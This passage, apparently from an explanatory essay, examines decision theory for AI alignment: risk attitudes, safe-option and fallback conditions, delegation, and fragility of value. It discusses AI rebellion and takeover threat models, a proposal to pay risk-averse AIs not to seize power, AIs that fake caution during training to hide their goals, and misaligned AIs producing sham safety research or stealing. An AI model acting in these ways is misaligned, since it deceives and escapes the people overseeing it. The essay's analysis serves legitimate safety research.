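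Buchak's example is a driver who finds that the back seatbelts in a shared car don't work. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off without working seatbelts, but may fix them and arrive late without asking, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk. Buchak argues that this asymmetry is part of ordinary moral thinking, but gives no further justification for it.

An AI that follows the principle meets the safe-option condition for every reasonable attitude the user might have. The principle also limits over-caution more than the condition does, because the AI must match the user's attitude when it knows what that attitude is.

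Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that the principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. If a financial planner is more cautious than the client, the client misses a chance of higher income and has grounds for complaint. Treating losses as more important than missed gains already assumes strong risk aversion, so the principle can't justify a cautious default to someone who doubts that assumption.

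The choice of a default can be compared to a choice between two tuberculosis tests. Test A misses 10% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, while test B misses 1% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 have the disease, A misses ten cases and flags nine healthy people, and B misses one case and flags 90. B is better only if missing a case is more than nine times as bad as treating a healthy person.

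A developer can weigh the two errors in attitudes to risk in the same way. Suppose users might value the $100 bet at $6.25, $25 or $50, and all three attitudes are reasonable. Under Buchak's principle, the AI values the bet at $6.25 and so takes a sure $10 instead. This costs a user who values the bet at $50 the equivalent of $40, while betting would have cost the most cautious user only $3.75. If the sure amount is $45, taking it costs the boldest user $5, while betting costs the most cautious user $38.75. If a dollar matters equally to each user, the better default depends on the sure amount and on how common each attitude is. The seatbelt example is persuasive partly because a short delay is much less serious than an injury.

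### A hundred users with the same bet

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whom an AI such as a self-driving car, trading agent or nursing robot stands in for when it takes risks. This is the moral proxy problem. If the AI stands in for its user, its designers should frame each choice as the user would. Alternatively, they could consider the combined effect of all the choices that AIs of this type make.

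The two approaches can differ when the AIs affect each other. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), a short account of the same argument, gives the example of finding the driving style that is safest when every self-driving car uses it. The approaches can also differ when the AIs' choices don't affect each other, if those choices involve risk.

Suppose each of 100 users would refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. An AI that matches its users' caution refuses all 100 bets. The table shows what the AI gives up if the bets are independent.

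| | One bet | Total of 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | $50 | $5,000 |
| Standard deviation | $150 | $1,500 |
| Chance of losing money | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 2,300 |

Taking all the bets loses money only if 33 or fewer of them win. By refusing them all, the AI gives up an average gain of $5,000 to avoid a tiny chance of an overall loss.

If the users agree beforehand to share the total equally, each has an expected gain of $50 with a standard deviation of only $15, which almost everyone would accept. The AI can then take all 100 bets without breaking the safe-option condition, because sharing changes the lottery that each user faces. Without sharing, about 50 users lose $100 each on a bet they would have refused. The expected total gain of $5,000 is a reason to override their refusals only if the total matters more than what happens to each person.

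The argument is easier to accept when one person faces all the bets, because that person receives the gains as well as the losses. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that many people would refuse a single bet with an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $750 but would be more willing to accept 100 such bets. (They put the average gain at $250 per bet, but it is $125.) The chance of losing money overall on 100 bets is about 7%. If AIs let people make far more decisions of this kind, caution about each one will make less sense.

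But someone who would refuse the bet at every level of wealth cannot accept 100 of them and still maximise expected utility. After 99 bets, they would refuse the last one whatever their wealth, so they prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, they prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Paul Samuelson published this argument in 1963. It doesn't apply to a person with utility √x, who would refuse a single bet of $200 against $100 only if their total wealth were below $112.50.

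*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, a talk abstract from the Global Priorities Institute, describes a dilemma about how cautious an AI should be. People's attitudes to small and large gambles tend to be inconsistent with each other under expected utility theory, but the theory doesn't determine which attitude should change. An AI that copies people's caution about small bets may have to be absurdly cautious about large ones, as Rabin's theorem shows. If it is instead nearly risk-neutral about small bets, it will take many that its users would refuse.

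### When the total is a poor guide

The argument for accepting the 100 bets fails if all the bets depend on the same event. The group then has an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000, and each user's equal share of that is the bet they refused. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of bets raises the standard deviation of the total from $1,500 to about $4,950. The chance of an overall loss is then roughly one in six, if the total is approximately normally distributed.

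Copies of one AI are likely to make correlated mistakes. If they all believe a bet has a 50% chance of winning when the true chance is 30%, each bet loses $10 on average, and taking 100 of them raises the chance of an overall loss to more than 75%. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading as an example of what fast, numerous and correlated automated systems can cause.

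Some losses also can't be shared. If losing the bet means a serious injury instead of $100, the winners can compensate the injured with money but can't take on part of the injury. And a user who loses their last $100 may not be able to wait for a share of the winnings, or to take the later bets that would make up for the loss.

Bold AIs can also impose risks on people who don't use them. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to traffic in Chicago, which sometimes moves 20 miles per hour over the limit, so cautious drivers have to speed to keep up. If many AIs in a market take large risks, cautious people may have to take risks they dislike to compete.

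### AIs that are cautious about their own resources

Forethought proposes that an AI should take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing when the money would be its own. Such caution would make it cheap to pay AIs not to seize power.

In the main example, an AI with w dollars has utility 1 − e^(−0.01w). Suppose it thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that there is a 51% chance people will keep a promise to pay it. Its utility can never exceed 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5, even if the prize is the whole universe. An offer of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)), which is above 0.5 when x is $394. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth $394 to it.

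The safe-option condition, by contrast, concerns outcomes for the user. An assistant could match its user perfectly without wanting money for itself. An AI that wants to turn the world into paperclips could have exactly the utility function above and still fail the condition.

Forethought notes that the right payments can make an AI that is cautious about its own wealth adopt any attitude to risk with someone else's. Hedge funds similarly design bonuses so that risk-averse traders act almost neutrally with the fund's money. Suppose a client has utility √x for x dollars. The client could pay the AI nothing for a result of $0, 50.1 cents for $25 and 100.5 cents for $100. These payments raise the AI's utility in proportion to the client's, so the AI finds a sure $25 for the client exactly as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the client sets payments this way for every possible result,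 the AI agrees with the client about all lotteries, provided that it cares about the results only because they determine its pay.

If the AI applied its own utility function directly to users' money, the results would be very different. The AI would pay about $35 to avoid one of the bets that win $200 or lose $100, and $3,554 to avoid all 100, although together they gain $5,000 on average. It would also refuse any gain, however large, that carried a one in 100 million chance of losing $2,000.

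Forethought considers this rigidity an advantage in an AI's preferences over its own resources. An AI with exponential utility doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer. If it dislikes a bet, it also dislikes any number of independent repetitions of that bet, so repetition gives neither the AI nor a group of its copies a reason to abandon caution.

### Objections and replies

The scheme stops working once an AI is more confident of a successful rebellion than of being paid. Forethought accepts this, but expects weaker AIs to come first. People could pay those AIs to reveal their goals and help make later AIs safe.

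Some critics would prefer AIs to be risk-neutral, so that they rebel early, when they will probably fail. A failed rebellion would be strong evidence of danger, whereas a cautious AI might keep working for pay until it was powerful enough to win. But this approach risks a successful rebellion. A safer test is to give an AI a modest sum to spend as it likes. If it bought paperclips, for example, that would reveal what it wants, though the public would probably take this less seriously than an attempted takeover.

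Another difficulty is that people may get only the quality of work they can check. A misaligned AI could be paid for safety research that looks sound but isn't. Forethought suggests auditing some of the work in depth, having another AI criticise it, or paying later, when people can judge it better. If payment comes after five years, the $394 offer rises to about $633. Paying later depends on the AI expecting that people will be able to recognise good work by then and will pay for it.

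Outsiders might also try to buy the AI's cooperation. An AI with this utility function would turn down a 50% chance of the whole universe from an outsider in favor of a 51% chance of $394 from its developer. But if the AI trusted the outsider more than its developer, the developer could not make up the difference by raising its offer.

Strong risk aversion could make an AI disobey instructions that slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe. If it valued only human welfare, it might even try to end humanity to prevent a small risk of something worse. Forethought replies that paying the AI helps, because it can spend the money on making a catastrophe less bad. If the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of being paid and able to spend the money even in a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that make the catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. For an instruction that makes the catastrophe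 1,000 times as likely, that chance would have to be 99.9%. The proposal therefore recommends against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare, and prefers AIs that follow instructions within set limits.

We also don't know whether training on small gambles would change how an AI responds to a real opportunity to seize power. In the experiments with astronomical prizes, the effects of training transferred substantially but unreliably, and an AI with hidden goals could pretend to be cautious during training. Forethought suggests that because risk aversion is simple, AIs may learn it before they can deceive their trainers, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

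Training for even more caution could create a different danger. Suppose an AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates if its risk-aversion coefficient is 0.01 per dollar, but steals if the coefficient is above about 0.07.

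## From agreement on comparisons to overall alignment

The conditions compare options two at a time, but an AI usually has to pick one from a longer menu. The table shows what the human can count on when the AI picks an option it ranks at least as high as every other. For the one-way conditions, the table uses the strict versions.

| Condition | Guarantee about the AI's choice |
|---|---|
| Full agreement | It is the human's own best option, or tied for best |
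| Safe-option condition | The human finds it at least as good as every sure outcome on the menu |
| Fallback condition | The human finds it at least as good as the fallback, if the fallback is on the menu |

The last two guarantees hold because if the human strictly preferred the sure outcome or the fallback to the AI's choice, the AI would too, so it would have chosen differently.

The safe-option condition guarantees little if the menu contains no sure outcome. For example, an AI that cares almost only about avoiding $0 satisfies the condition for a human whose utility for $x is √x. But if this AI is offered a 99% chance of $100 or a 99.1% chance of one cent, with $0 otherwise, it chooses the chance of one cent.

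Losing the fallback can be worse. Suppose an AI flies a delivery drone and its fallback is to land, which has utility 0.

| Outcome | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 5 | 5 |
| Landing | 0 | 0 |
| Crash in a field | −10 | −200 |
| Crash into a house | −100 | −150 |

The AI's utility is never above the human's, so it meets the fallback condition. But if a motor fails and the drone can no longer land, the AI crashes it into the house, which is ten times as bad for the human as crashing it into the field. The safe-option condition would prevent this, because both crashes are sure outcomes and the human prefers the one in the field.

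### Agreement on almost every pair

Suppose a human strictly ranks 100 options, and an AI has the same ranking except that it moves the human's worst option to the top. The two rankings differ on 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so the AI agrees with the human on 98% of pairs. Yet when choosing from all 100 options, it picks the human's worst. With 1,000 options, the same change leaves 99.8% agreement, and the AI still picks the human's worst option from the full set.

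The AI picks the misplaced option whenever it appears. Testing on pairs hides this problem because the option appears in only 2% of random pairs, compared with 10% of random menus of ten options and half of all menus of fifty.

Low agreement can also be harmless. An AI that shares the human's favourite among 100 options but reverses the order of the other 99 agrees on only 2% of pairs, yet it still picks that favourite from the full menu. A limit on the size of errors is more informative than a limit on their number. If the AI's utilities are all within ε of the human's, its choice from a menu of any length is at most 2ε worse for the human than the best option.

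### When a small error leads to the worst outcome

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for an AI that chooses between states of the world. In the paper's model, training guarantees that the AI's values resemble the human's in some specified way. The AI then optimises, making the states it values most ever more likely as its power grows. The AI's values are catastrophic if this drives the expected human value to its minimum, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimisation.

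In the first version, there are finitely many states, and human and AI values share a scale from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). Training guarantees that the AI's values differ from the human's in at most a fraction β of states. If the human does not value all states equally and considers none of them perfect, catastrophic values can satisfy this guarantee exactly when β is at least one divided by the number of states, which means the guarantee allows an error in at least one state.

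The paper's example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. The human gives the four possible settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. An AI that copies the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1 is wrong about only a quarter of the settings, but it causes the crash because it values that setting most.

Catastrophic values require more errors if some states are already perfect. With m perfect states and at least three different levels of human value, catastrophic values must be wrong about at least m + 1 states. An AI that is wrong only about the crash would then be indifferent between the crash and the perfect states, so the result would depend on how it optimises.

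The second version has a continuous range of states, and the human's and the AI's value functions are both continuous and run from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the two values differ by more than α with probability less than β, for states drawn from a distribution with a density. Cross and colleagues prove that, for every human value function and every positive α and β, an AI with catastrophic values can meet this guarantee. The main step in the proof adds a spike to the AI's values at the human's worst state, so narrow that random sampling almost always misses it. If the values never differed by more than α, the human would value the AI's favourite state at most 2α less than their own, so the damage comes entirely from the states where the values differ by more than α.

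In the third version, the AI cares about everything the human cares about and differs only in how it makes trade-offs. Human value and the AI's value both rise with each of several attributes. A combination of attribute levels is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible levels are bounded, pursuing the AI's values can reduce human value to a given level exactly when some efficient combination is that bad for the human. For example, a restaurant's AI might care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and still serve as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all. An AI that respects unanimity among several people has similar freedom, because unanimity does not determine how much weight each person's preferences get.

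These theorems show that catastrophic values can pass the tests, but not how likely training is to produce such values. Cross and colleagues call their spike unnatural and expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They recommend designs that optimise less, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options. In the menu of 100 options, a quantilizer that chooses from its top ten has a 10% chance of picking the human's worst option and a 90% chance of picking one of the human's nine best.

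An AI that meets the strict safe-option condition without exception cannot have catastrophic values in any of these models, because it ranks all sure outcomes as the human does. But a developer who checks the condition on random samples can miss a spike, as the training does in the second version.

### Measuring a catastrophe from a baseline

Defining catastrophe as ending in the human's worst possible state sets an extreme standard. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that this standard describes a malicious AI, while most researchers worry about an AI that does terrible damage while pursuing something else. Measuring the shortfall from the best possible result has the opposite fault, because an AI can fall short of the best and still help.

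They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the AI. The orthogonal value is what the designer can expect from a course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences. Formally, its probability distribution is the one that the shortest computer program can describe, and it is independent of the designer's preferences. For a number η from 0 to 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

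V ≤ baseline − η(baseline − orthogonal).

The number η is the share of existing and expected benefits that the AI destroys. The definition assumes that the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value, which is normally true where people have spent a long time improving things.

In the main numerical example, the state of the world is a position on a 48 × 48 grid. Two squares are placed at random, one good to be near and the other bad. People have already moved close to the good square and tend to keep approaching it. The baseline is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the position they have reached and 3.7 from further progress. The orthogonal value is 0, because a position unrelated to the designer's preferences is as likely to be near the bad square as the good one. An AI that achieves 3.9 is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

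The baseline resembles a fallback, but not deploying an AI can be very different from deploying one that does nothing. In this example, the AI controls every move once it is running, so if it always stays put, it achieves only 4.1 and destroys 47% of the difference between the two reference points. An AI could meet the fallback condition for "stay put" and still perform this badly. The condition protects the baseline only if the fallback leaves people free to act as they would have without the AI.

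Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft to explain why falling to the orthogonal value would be catastrophic. Players spend a long time building a city out of blocks, and a random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain no city. It would be very unlikely to contain what the designer fears most, such as a city of giant spiders, so the orthogonal value is far above the worst case. This argument is informal, and it depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description.

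### Right preferences, wrong beliefs

An AI can share all of a person's preferences over lotteries and still choose badly because it misjudges which lottery an action will produce. Suppose both have utility √x for x dollars. The AI can take a sure $16 for the person or make an investment that it believes has an even chance of paying $100 or nothing. It values that lottery as much as a sure $25, so it invests. If the true chance of success is 20%, the investment is worth the same to the person as a sure $4. The AI still satisfies the safe-option condition, because it too would prefer a sure $16 to a 20% chance of $100.

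The loss from errors in probability has a limit similar to the one for errors in utility. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the AI is never wrong by more than δ about the probability of any event, the expected utility of its choice is at most 2δ below that of the best option.

Longer menus make mistaken beliefs more dangerous. Suppose each of 100 actions has a utility of −1 for the human, and the fallback has a utility of 0. The AI has the same preferences, but it estimates each action's utility with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5. Each action has a 2.3% chance of looking better than the fallback. With 100 actions, there is a 90% chance that at least one looks better, in which case an AI that takes its estimates at face value will choose an action that is worse than the fallback. The AI can reduce this problem by distrusting estimates that are unusually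 high for that kind of action.

### Accepting each step and rejecting the plan

Sequences of choices create another difficulty if the human violates independence. Consider the pessimistic person from earlier, who has utility √x for x dollars and weighting function g(p) = p². The person has $97, which an AI can exchange for a game that starts with a coin toss. On heads, the person gets $100. On tails, the AI chooses whether to give the person $100 or a gamble with an 80% chance of $400 and a 20% chance of nothing.

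| Comparison | Safer option | Other option | Person prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss, planning to take $100 on tails | Keep $97 | Play, worth $100 | Play |
| After tails | Take $100 | Gamble, worth $163.84 | Gamble |
| Before the toss, planning to gamble on tails | Keep $97 | Play, worth $94.09 | Keep $97 |

After tails, the gamble has a value of 0.8² · 20 = 12.8, the same as a sure $163.84. Before the toss, the plan to gamble if the coin lands tails gives a 50% chance of $100, a 40% chance of $400 and a 10% chance of nothing. Its value is 0.9² · 10 + 0.4² · 10 = 9.7, the same as a sure $94.09. An AI that follows the person's preferences at each step therefore carries out a plan that the person would have rejected at the start.

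The safe-option condition permits this plan if it applies to single steps, because the person prefers each step to the sure amount on offer. But it forbids the plan if it applies to whole plans, because the person prefers a sure $97. The AI could instead commit to taking the $100 on tails, which is the best plan as judged at the start. But if the coin lands tails, the AI has to overrule the person, who by then wants to gamble. The AI could also foresee this problem and keep the $97.

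This conflict cannot arise if the person maximises expected utility, because the $100 on heads then has no effect on the comparison after tails. If the person has the Allais preferences, however, a developer has to decide whether the AI should follow the preferences the person has at the start or those they have at each step.

### When to delegate

Perfect agreement is unlikely, so people need to know when an imperfect AI is still worth using. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a decision that depends on the AI's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and the options available to it (its reach).

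If the human and the AI have the same utilities, the human should be willing to delegate every decision exactly when she totally trusts the AI's beliefs. This means that whenever she learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least t, she also expects it to be at least t. (The result comes from a 2021 paper by Kevin Dorst and colleagues.)

Herrmann and colleagues prove that if utilities can differ, delegating every decision also requires agreement. Once the human learns what the AI believes and values, the AI must strictly prefer one act to another whenever she does. This is the strict one-way condition on all pairs, applied to acts instead of lotteries. For lotteries with known probabilities, it amounts to full agreement. The theorem assumes that the AI knows its own beliefs and values and that the range of possible acts is rich enough.

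Delegating a limited set of decisions requires much less. Suppose an AI gives rain a 60% chance on days when it will rain and a 40% chance on days when it won't. Someone who can only guess should let this AI decide on any bet about rain. But if they knew its forecast, they would disagree with it about some bets. A 60% forecast means that it will rain, yet the AI would refuse to pay 90 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains.

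One of the paper's examples is meant to show that delegating to someone with different values can be beneficial. A box is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice cares about the average payoff, which is −$12.50, so she would leave the box closed. Bob first learns one amount that is not in the box, then decides for her. His utility is √x for a gain of x and −√x for a loss of x. This function shrinks the large loss more than the gains, although the paper calls Bob risk-averse. Without any information, he would open a box that Alice would refuse, so he fails the fallback condition when the fallback is to leave the box closed.

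The paper wrongly concludes that Alice should pay Bob $50 to decide. Over the 12 equally likely cases, Bob's decisions bring her an average of $22.92 before his fee, and even someone with Alice's own values and Bob's information would bring her only $29.17. The paper's general point still holds if Bob charges less than $22.92. Its scoring formula is also unreliable, because it counts each gain twice, as a gain and as an avoided error. The formula favours accepting a bet with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $15, which loses $2.50 on average.

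Bob's options can matter more to Alice than his values. If he can open better boxes than she can, she may gain by delegating to him even if he is badly misaligned. She would gain even if he tried to minimise her payoff, as long as his worst option were better than her best.

If an AI has accurate beliefs and meets the strict fallback condition, someone who would otherwise choose the fallback cannot expect to lose by delegating to it, apart from any fee. But delegating can leave people worse off if they would otherwise take good gambles, because the AI may be too cautious to take them.

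### Limiting what the AI can influence

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that wants either to help or to do harm, and nobody can tell which. A designer decides which facts about patients to show the AI, and the AI reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment. The designer then treats every group in which at least half the patients seem to need it. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The AI can lie, but its report must be consistent with what the designer already knows.

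Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer shows the AI a fact that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, for an average payoff of 0.4. At worst, the AI claims that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody else does. That claim fits the known total of 40%, but the designer then treats 60% of patients, none of whom need it, for a payoff of −0.6. If the designer shows the AI nothing, the payoff is 0 because the designer treats nobody. If the designer weighs only these two extremes, sharing the fact is worthwhile only if the AI is more than 60% likely to be helpful.

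A designer with less trust can show the AI a fact that singles out a small group. If 25% of patients need treatment and the fact is true of 1% of patients, a harmful AI can cause at most that 1% to be treated wrongly. It can't make the designer treat the other 99%, because at most 25 in 99 of them need it. Fudenberg and Liang find that the designer should reveal facts that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment and leave the other patients together.

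This protection doesn't depend on the AI's preferences, because it limits the effect of any choice the AI makes. It may be stricter than necessary, since the worst case assumes an AI that wants the exact opposite of what the designer wants.

### Are preferences the right target?

Even an AI that matched a person's preferences exactly might not be aligned in the sense people want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences come from people's values and reasons, which we overlook if we treat preferences as the final standard. Preferences also change over time, adapt to deprivation or addiction, and respond to social pressure. An AI that aims to satisfy them may therefore have a reason to change them. Some preferences, such as an angry person's wish to hurt someone, are unacceptable, and expected utility theory, which describes how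 to pursue preferences, has no test for which ones deserve to be pursued.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI with standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. A good assistant, for instance, admits uncertainty about what someone wants, leaves hard choices to them and refuses to harm others.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common the preference-based approach is. They examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% didn't define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose from papers that cite at least one of four influential works, three of which have "human feedback" or "human preferences" in their titles. The raters also often disagreed.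 Their agreement on whether a paper defined values was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

An AI can respect someone's attitude to risk without treating preferences as the whole of alignment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a good assistant has to learn each user's preferences, and that matching preferences is adequate for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. It is natural to require that a financial assistant not gamble with a client's savings against the client's wishes, and the safe-option condition is a precise statement of part of that requirement.

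The conditions differ in how far they let an AI follow standards other than the user's preferences. Under full agreement, an AI must help a user who wants to hurt someone. The safe-option condition has the same fault, because it requires the AI to rank sure outcomes as the user does. The one-way fallback condition avoids this fault, because if refusing is the fallback, the AI can lower its utility for harmful outcomes by any amount and still meet the condition.

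The reply is weaker when the user's own preferences have adapted to bad circumstances. Someone used to deprivation may prefer the status quo to a risky change that would probably help them, and an AI bound by the fallback condition must leave them where they are. A developer could instead use the preferences the person would have if better informed. The theorems would still apply, but they don't determine which preferences those are.

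### Conditions that are hard to train

Training an AI to follow a condition that refers to human preferences is also likely to be harder than training it to follow a simple rule about its own behaviour, because human preferences are complicated.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a rule under which an AI has preferences only between courses of events of the same length, where the length is the time until shutdown. Such an AI can prefer one way of working for an hour to another, but it has no preference between shutting down after an hour and shutting down after two. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the AI maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths. The rule doesn't refer to human preferences, so developers wouldn't have to teach the AI when people want it to shut down. But the rule also doesn't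 determine what the AI prefers within a given length, so it doesn't guarantee a result that people find at least as good as shutdown.

How far the objection applies to the safe-option condition depends on the outcomes. When they are amounts of money for the user, nearly everyone ranks them the same way, and a developer can make the AI cautious enough for many people. For example, an AI with fourth-root utility meets the condition for every user whose utility for an amount x is x raised to a power of ¼ or more. The developer doesn't need to know which power, but the AI will be too cautious for bolder users.

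When the outcomes are medical treatments, holidays or policies, the AI has to learn how the person ranks all of them before its caution is useful, and the objection applies in full. An AI can easily meet the fallback condition by always shutting down, but to do useful work as well, it must either learn which risks the person would accept or ask the person.

Simple targets can also be hard to train. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues used a single fixed level of caution as their target, and their models still didn't follow it reliably at astronomical stakes.
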